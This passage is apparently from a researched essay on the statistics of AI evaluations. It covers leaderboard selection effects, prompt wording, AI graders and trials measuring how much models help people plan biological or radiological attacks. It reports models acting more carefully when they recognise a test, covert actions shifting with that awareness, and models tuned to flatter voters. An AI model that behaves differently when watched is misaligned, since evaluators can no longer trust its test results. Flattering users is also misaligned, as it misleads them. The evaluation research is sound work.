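A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51.4 per cent. Small leads therefore take thousands of votes to establish.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised the Arena leaderboard for letting companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the best. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

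Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. The highest of 27 equally noisy scores is on average about two standard errors above the true score. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator, LMArena, objected that the two scores are consistent with equal quality because their intervals overlap. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that could publish only the score of 1,069 would still have gained from luck.

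The operators had a better case on the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation showed gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of the paper and 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena pointed out that these figures depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Messing's later analysis supports the operators. With 27 versions and a median of 163 matches per model, the expected gain was 45 points, but at 3,464 votes, the median for a new model, it was about 10 points, which is still enough to overtake a close rival.

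A company can also gain by choosing between versions that really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena says the purpose of a good benchmark is to help companies find their best model. But "best" means most popular with LMArena's voters, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update had also been popular with users. Meta tested a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to please human judges. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025).

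Arena still allows companies to test several private versions, but it marks a score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. New votes dilute the effect of luck, and discarding the earlier votes would remove it. Neither would help if a company had tuned the model to voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every private score and limiting companies to perhaps three versions at a time. Publishing the scores would at least show readers how much selection had taken place, much as a trial registry does.

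### Models that recognise a test

People sometimes behave differently when they know researchers are watching, and the counterpart in models is called evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a safety test may behave more carefully than in ordinary use, and the test then makes it look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models with public weights and found that all of them distinguish internally between tests and real use.

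Vohra and Ravikiran varied how obvious their audit was. In the transparent version, four applicants had identical applications but names suggesting different races. In the disguised version, the applications also differed in quality. They then showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what the request had been for.

| | Transparent audit | Disguised audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
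| Model calls it a fairness test when asked openly | 89% | 2% |
| Model calls it a fairness test in a multiple-choice question | 100% | 70% |
| Model ranks all four applicants equal | 100% | 0% |

The experiment shows that the transparent audit can't detect bias, but not whether recognising the audit caused the ties, so it doesn't establish that models hide their preferences when they notice a test. In one control condition, the models also tied every list of identical applicants who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may simply mean that the applications were the same. In another, the names didn't differ by race, but the models still called 74 per cent of the disguised lists fairness tests in the multiple-choice question. The listed answers seem to have suggested the idea to them.

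To isolate the effect of awareness, researchers have to change it while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes several such experiments. Schoen and others (2025) edited a model's written reasoning to add or remove statements about being tested, which changed how often the model took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed awareness by steering models' activations, which altered safety-relevant behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models. So awareness affects behaviour, but no single correction would turn a test score into an estimate of behaviour in real use. Steering may also have changed other things, as it did when the warmer chatbots became more sycophantic.

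A model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, so reading the reasoning isn't a sufficient check. A better precaution is to take test prompts from real use where privacy allows, and to report how often the model identifies them as tests.

### Wording and AI graders

Small changes in wording can alter a model's answers, and Messing cites a study in which formatting alone moved accuracy by as much as 76 points. The effect is often much smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9 and 85.3 per cent. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before the model gave an answer. Counting these responses as wrong would have made wording look like the main source of error, when the fault was in how the experiment recorded answers.

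Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from using a single wording. Suppose scores vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 10,000 questions and the variances used earlier, the usual standard error is 0.5 points, but the uncertainty about other wordings is still just over 3 points. Researchers have to use several wordings, and should choose them in advance. Otherwise they can pick the wording that gives the best result, which may not replicate. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that the top-ranked wording often changes when the evaluation is repeated under different conditions, especially with small samples.

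AI graders cause a similar problem because their standards differ. Messing had three of them judge 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences connected with the choice of grader accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in the average score, while wording alone accounted for less than half a per cent. On Arena matches, averaging across three graders and five wordings raised agreement with human voters from 67.0 to 72.5 per cent.

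As with human graders, averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. If the graders all prefer whichever answer comes first, researchers can swap the order. For other errors, researchers can check the grader against a sample marked by people. If a grader passes 90 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones, and passes 62 per cent overall, the true share of good answers is:

(0.62 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 60 per cent

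*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes these error rates in the estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of question. They may also differ between models. If the grader passes 30 per cent of one model's bad answers and 20 per cent of another's, applying the same correction to both would leave a false difference between their scores.

### Familiar questions and connected runs

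A model may have seen the test questions, or others very like them, in training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in the training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI grader, so the result doesn't show that models would gain as much on the live leaderboard. This objection to the size of the gain is reasonable, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve on one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

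Test questions that a model saw during training can bias even a paired comparison. If only one of two models has seen the questions, the comparison favours that model. If researchers test one model under two conditions, it may repeat a memorised answer in both, which would hide a real effect. New or private questions are the best protection.

Runs can also affect one another. Restarting a model clears the conversation, but an agent may have left files in a shared folder or changed a database that the next agent uses. If agents in the treatment condition leave useful notes, agents in the control condition may find them, which is the same kind of spillover as when employees share templates. Researchers can give every run a fresh copy of its environment and randomise the order of the conditions. If agents have to share an environment, the environment becomes the unit of randomisation, so 50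 agents in five shared environments provide only five independent units.

Researchers can check their experimental setup by comparing a model with itself, so that the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. At a 5 per cent threshold, about five in every 100 of these comparisons should be significant by chance. If 20 are, the error bars are too narrow, or something other than the treatment differs between the two conditions.

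## Carrying results to other people, models and dates

A trial estimates an effect for the people, model, task and date it studied. Decisions based on the trial usually concern different conditions, such as next year's model or people who have had longer to practise. Deaton and Cartwright's warning about casual generalisation matters a great deal here because the treatment keeps changing after the trial ends.

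Arithmetic can correct for some differences between people. If a trial measures the effect separately in several groups, the effect in another population is a weighted average:

effect in the new population = Σ (group's share of that population × effect in that group)

Suppose AI adds 2 points for new users and 12 points for regular users. A trial in which 80 per cent of participants are new users finds an average effect of 4 points. In a firm where 70 per cent of staff are regular users, the same estimates imply an effect of (0.3 × 2) + (0.7 × 12) = 9 points. This reweighting works only if the firm's staff resemble the trial's participants in everything else that affects the gain, and only for groups that took part in the trial. It can't estimate the effect of a 2027 model from a 2025 trial, because no participant used that model.

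Misuse trials can't recruit real attackers, so the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed used students, professionals or subject experts instead, whose motives and constraints differ from those of attackers. One team studying legal work also used substitutes, recruiting law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Trials also have to use some tasks as proxies for others, and an interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to a weapon doesn't rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

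### Gains now and gains after practice

The same interviewee complained that people often confuse how much users gain from a model today with how much they would gain from it in a few years, once they are much better at using AI. A trial estimates only today's gain, unless its participants are already as skilled as future users will be.

The AI group in the 2025 laboratory trial probably got less help from the models than it could have. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, reports that 40 per cent of the group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Other companies can also take months to build useful tools around a new model. A model from mid-2025 might therefore help people more in 2027 than it did when it was new.

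Comparing assisted people with the model alone gives a rough idea of how much better they could do. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the online biology study, novices with AI scored 25.3 per cent on a molecular biology test, while the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent. The novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying that model's answers, if they had known which model to copy. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, though the study did not randomise how much they deferred.

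However, people using a model can score higher than the model does alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, novices with AI scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. A few participants found the questions posted online, which may explain some of that lead, and the researchers stopped that test early. A better way to estimate the gain after practice is to follow the same people for months and see whether their uplift is still rising at the end.

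### Why the online study found a large gain

The online study reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Estimated accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or about three and a half times as high. If accuracy without AI was 5 per cent, the interval implies that accuracy with AI was between 2.4 and 5.3 times as high.

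In the laboratory trial, AI made no significant difference to the primary outcome. The later analysis that pooled the tasks put success on a typical task at 1.42 times the controls' rate, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This barely overlaps with the online study's interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Nor are the models, since both studies used leading models from 2025. The studies differed in almost everything else:

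| | Online study | Laboratory trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Assignment | Alternating conditions for 10 people, random for 47 | Random |
| Work | Answering questions, coding and design problems | Handling cells, DNA and a harmless virus |
| Time | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Eight weeks |
| Outcome | Accuracy across many questions | Success at all three core procedures |

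The obvious explanation, physical skill, holds only in some circumstances. Suppose 20 of 100 novices have the physical skill to carry out a procedure, and AI raises the number who find the right method from 30 to 60. If physical skill is unrelated to finding the method, the number who succeed rises from 6 to 12. AI still doubles the success rate, but the gain is 6 percentage points instead of 30, and a trial of 153 people would probably miss it. If all 20 physically skilled novices would have found the method without AI, 20 succeed either way. So a need for physical skill always makes the gain harder to detect, but it removes the gain altogether only when the people with that skill didn't need the advice.

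The models may also have given worse help in the laboratory. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a novice whose cell culture is dying has to notice the problem and describe it to the model. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from mid-2025 handled poor prompts much worse than models from 2026 do. That could explain why models that did well on written tests gave so much wrong advice in the laboratory.

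On one task in the online study, AI didn't help. Participants had to solve a long virology design problem, and everyone got the published paper that describes the key method. The controls averaged 58.2 per cent and the AI group 53.4 per cent, which the researchers regard as statistically similar. They suggest that participants who had been handed the paper needed only to read and understand it, not search for it. If so, some of the AI's advantage on other tasks came from finding the right source, and a person who already had it would gain less. This is weak evidence, because participants accidentally received incomplete instructions.

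Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took. On one virology test, the novices scored 27.7 per cent and the experts 22.2 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the researchers meant to give the novices ample time, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot knows as much virology as a virologist.

Other trials also tend to find larger gains in written tasks than in laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The controlled trials with models from 2023 and early 2024 found no significant uplift. Two later trials of written work found large gains, while the three laboratory studies found no clear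 effect. Better models could explain the change in the written trials, but so could differences in tasks and participants between research teams. Trials by one developer allow a closer comparison, and Anthropic has run trials with novices on both Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.

### Novices or experts?

Some biosecurity researchers think novices were the wrong people to recruit for the laboratory trial. Experts know what to ask and can spot bad advice, so they should benefit from a better model well before novices do. By the time a trial detects uplift in novices, the model may have been helping trained people for years. Past attackers were often trained too. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and a senior American biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001.

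The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. If one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means, a population of 300 million contains 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates contain only 0.2 on average. To add the same risk, AI would have to raise each expert's chance of success by 1,500 times as many percentage points as each novice's. The calculation assumes that biologists are no more likely than anyone else to attempt an attack, and that would-be attackers never recruit or train specialists, though Aum Shinrikyo did. It also leaves out the many people in between, such as biology graduates.

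Gupta and colleagues exclude experts from their trial for two reasons. They argue that experts can already plan an attack, so including them would confuse existing ability with help from AI and inflate the measured effect. This is a mistake in a controlled trial, because the experts in the control group have the same ability and it cancels out. Their better reason is that developers' safety frameworks mostly concern people who couldn't pose a serious threat without the model, and experts could. But excluding experts still leaves out trained biologists who lack one crucial piece of knowledge.

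Which group to study depends on the decision. METR distinguishes between when a company should start developing safeguards and when those safeguards have to work reliably. Uplift among experts is a good trigger for starting, because it should appear earlier and safeguards take months to build. Uplift among novices means far more people could do harm, so the safeguards need to be in place by then.

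No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps experts in a laboratory, though developers have tested experts on written plans. Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial with 33 biologists with doctorates. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, significantly higher than the 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders judged that none of the plans was fully viable.

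The ratio of those scores is 1.7. According to Gupta and colleagues' list, an earlier Anthropic trial, with eight to ten people per group, found a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. When controls score 0.37, even perfect answers would give a ratio of only 2.7. A threshold stated as a ratio is therefore harder to reach when the control group is skilled, and the lower ratio does not establish that the newer model helped less.

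System cards rarely give enough detail to settle such comparisons. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found it very difficult to tell from system cards whether participants had spent a day or a week, or whether they had taken a multiple-choice exam or planned an attack in depth. Gupta and colleagues' list gives no statistical method or model version for a small laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2025. A written plan that scores well may still fail in the laboratory, where evidence is most limited.

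### Comparing the interval with a threshold

People deciding whether to release a dangerous model need to know whether the effect could be large enough to matter, and a significance test doesn't show this. They can choose a threshold before the trial and compare it with the confidence interval. If the whole interval is below the threshold, the trial has ruled out an effect of that size. If it is all above, the model has crossed the threshold, and if it includes the threshold, the question is still open.

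Take a threshold of 1 point on a ten-point scale. Four imaginary trials show how this rule differs from one that counts a gain only if it is both significant and at least 1 point:

| Estimated gain | 95% interval | Rule requiring significance | Rule using the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | Below threshold | Below threshold |
| 0.8 | −0.6 to 2.2 | Below threshold | Open |
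| 1.4 | −0.2 to 3.0 | Below threshold | Open |
| 1.6 | 1.2 to 2.0 | Above threshold | Above threshold |

In the third trial, the best estimate is above the threshold, but the model still passes under the significance rule because the trial was too small. A developer could therefore pass by recruiting fewer people. Under the interval rule, a small trial is inconclusive, so the developer has a reason to run a larger one.

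The drawback is the number of people it takes to clear a harmless model. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. For a 90 per cent chance that the upper limit (one-sided, at 95 per cent) falls below the threshold, each group needs:

n = 2 × 2.927² × 2²/(threshold − true gain)²

To show that the model adds less than 1 point, a trial needs about 69 people per group if the model has no effect, and about 275 per group if the true gain is half a point.

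Choosing the threshold requires a judgement about how uplift affects the risk of real harm. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 0.7 per cent when the forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group and 5 per cent of the controls completed the core tasks.

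If a government made that fivefold uplift its threshold, the 2025 trial would be informative even though its result was not statistically significant. Four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks, and a rough 95 per cent interval from those counts ends below three times the control group's rate. That rules out a fivefold increase for those people and models, but not a doubling. The risk estimates are much less certain than the trial. The middle half of the forecasters' original answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, and 30 of the 65 who answered a second survey didn't change their estimate after learning the real result.

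### Amazon's threshold test

Gupta and colleagues ran their trial for Amazon on an unnamed model before its release. They recruited 527 people, most with a little relevant education, who wrote plans for an attack or, in the nuclear case, for smuggling material. One group used only internet search, and another also had the model. A third group spent six hours on a plan without the model, then four hours on another day revising it with the model. The 67 specialists who graded the plans did not know which ones involved AI, and staff had removed giveaways such as "the LLM told me".

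Amazon counted an uplift as material if, on at least one measure of quality, it was significant after a Bonferroni correction and was at least 10 per cent of that measure's scale. It had to meet both conditions on two tasks, writing a new plan and revising an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further and updated its filters, and Gupta and colleagues say the model was below the thresholds when they tested it again.

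Fixing a minimum effect size in advance is better than asking only whether an effect is significant, but the rule still depends on significance, so it has the weakness shown in the table. The biology trial compared 49 people who had the model with 90 who did not, and found no material uplift. Gupta and colleagues don't give a confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the trial ruled out a worrying gain or was too small to detect one.

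The test of revised plans also had no control group revising plans without the model, so any improvement on the second day could have come from four more hours of work.

Amazon tested reliability separately by comparing the graders' estimates of a plan's chance of success with the record of real plots. For radiological weapons, attackers released material in three of 42 known plots, so Amazon set the threshold at 7 per cent. Three releases in 42 plots are compatible with a true rate from about 1.5 to 19.5 per cent. This test had no control group either, so it can't show whether plans written without the model would also have passed.

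Technical specialists put the biological plans' average chance of causing mass casualties at 2.6 per cent, and specialists in terrorist operations put it at 19.6 per cent. Amazon used the lower estimate, which put the plans below the 4 per cent threshold. The average of the two estimates is 11 per cent, which is above the threshold. Both panels had estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed, so using the higher figure would have been more cautious.

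### A trial every six months

According to METR's post, AI companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, but a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year.

METR thinks the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run a complicated operation, is a bigger obstacle to trials than money. It compares a trial's cost with $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and an estimated $0.4 million for another. A company can cheaply rerun a benchmark, but not a trial, on every new model. METR replies that much of a benchmark's value lies in showing that models are still worse than experts, and that models now pass that point within months. A larger trial with 347 people per group,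 enough to detect a doubling of the controls' success rate, would cost $8.6 million at the same price per person. The real figure should be lower, because METR says most of the costs are fixed.

METR proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models. Companies would keep running benchmarks on every new model, and the trials would test whether the scores still predicted what people could do. This is more realistic than running a trial for every release. But checking a prediction requires trials of models with different scores, and two trials a year would provide only four data points in two years. By then, new models might all score close to the maximum. Giving one group an older model would provide two points from a single trial and measure progress under identical conditions.

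METR says adding a model is straightforward once participants are in place. That is true if everyone can use all the models, as in the laboratory trial, but such a trial can't show which model helped. Testing each model in a separate group would require many more people.

Even on this schedule, the evidence would be fairly old. If each trial lasted two months and its results appeared two months later, the latest published result would always describe models that were current four to ten months earlier. METR accepts a delay of this kind only when a company can tighten the safeguards on a model after release, and when misuse is unlikely enough that a few months of higher risk are tolerable. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public, so its trial needs to come before its release.

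### Continuous trials, phased releases and meta-analysis

METR also mentions a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models appeared. The long preparation would happen only once, since the team and laboratory would already be in place. Researchers would have to recruit controls continuously too, because comparing this month's AI users with last year's controls would mix the effect of the new model with the effects of everything else that had changed, including the AI in search engines. They would also need to correct for repeated testing, since checking a fresh batch of data every month at a 5 per cent threshold gives a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

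Phased releases can provide a control group at little extra cost. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that companies often can't give a new product to everybody at once, so they could work with researchers to decide who gets it first. Paskov and colleagues suggest that releases staggered by region, infrastructure limits or user tier might serve as natural experiments. User tiers are a poor choice because people who pay for early access are probably keener and more skilled than other users. Randomising the order of access would avoid this bias.

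The University of Maryland considered giving every instructor an AI study assistant for their courses, but decided to run a randomised study first, according to Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports the results for 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated reduction was 0.29 standard deviations, with a P value below 0.10 but apparently not below 0.05.

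Only about 15 per cent of the students with access used the assistant. If it affected only those students, the complier formula implies that it lowered their grades by 0.37/0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, which is hard to believe. Perhaps the assistant's arrival changed how instructors taught or how whole classes behaved, or perhaps the two groups had different instructors by chance. Either way, the trial gave the university a reason not to release the assistant everywhere, which a survey of satisfied users would not have done. Phased releases are less useful for studying misuse, because they release the model to the public before anyone has measured the risk.

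Meta-analysis combines the results of existing trials. Each trial usually gets a weight of 1/(SE² + τ²), where SE is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across trials. Suppose the combined estimate is a gain of 5 points with a standard error of 1, and τ is 6 points. The 95 per cent interval for the average effect runs from 3 to 7 points. But the effect in a new setting varies around that average, so its interval is:

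5 ± 1.96 × √(6² + 1²) = −7 to 17 points

More trials would narrow the confidence interval for the average effect but would hardly change the prediction interval for the effect in a new setting. A buyer choosing a tool for one office needs the prediction interval, which is wider. The trials in a meta-analysis also mostly involve older models, so the average may be out of date by the time it is published. Researchers can check whether effects are larger for newer models, but trials of newer models often also differ in their tasks and participants, which could explain the trend.

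Whether AI assistance appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. In a meta-analysis, Vaccaro and others (2024) found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. This is consistent with studies that find uplift, which compare people with AI to people without it. If a novice scores 5 alone, the model scores 30 alone and the two together score 17, AI has raised the novice's score by 12 points, but the pair is 13 points below the model. The 12-point gain is the relevant result for a hospital that requires a doctor to make the decision, but the 13-point gap would matter if the hospital could let the model decide alone.

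### Do results expire before publication?

Some do. A finding that a model is safe weakens as models improve, and a rough calculation shows how quickly. If uplift grows by a constant factor each year:

years until the finding expires = log(threshold/upper limit)/log(yearly growth factor)

For the core tasks in the laboratory trial, this example assumes an upper limit of 3 on uplift and uses the threshold of 5 that the forecasters' scenario suggests. If uplift doubled each year, the finding would hold for about nine months, until May 2026. If uplift quadrupled each year, the finding would hold for less than five months and would be out of date before the paper came out in February 2026. Nobody knows the real growth rate for laboratory work, because measuring it would require repeated laboratory trials of the same kind.

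A finding that AI models are dangerous stays valid longer than a finding that they are safe. If the models of 2025 had enabled many novices to complete the work, later models would presumably do so too, unless their developers had added effective safeguards. Productivity results go out of date sooner, whether they show that AI speeds work up or slows it down. METR's estimate that AI slowed software developers down was already doubtful a year later.

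The control group's results also remain partly useful as models change. METR points out that experts used to disagree about how many novices could do the laboratory work without AI, and the trial measured the rate. That rate will change as AI spreads through ordinary search tools, but probably more slowly than the models do.

Researchers can partly update an old trial by giving its participants' questions to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants in 2025. This costs far less than a new trial, but it can't show what the participants would have done with better advice, or what they would have asked next. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected 7 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11 per cent in 2030. If wrong advice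 was as large an obstacle as the reanalysis suggests, those forecasts may be too low.
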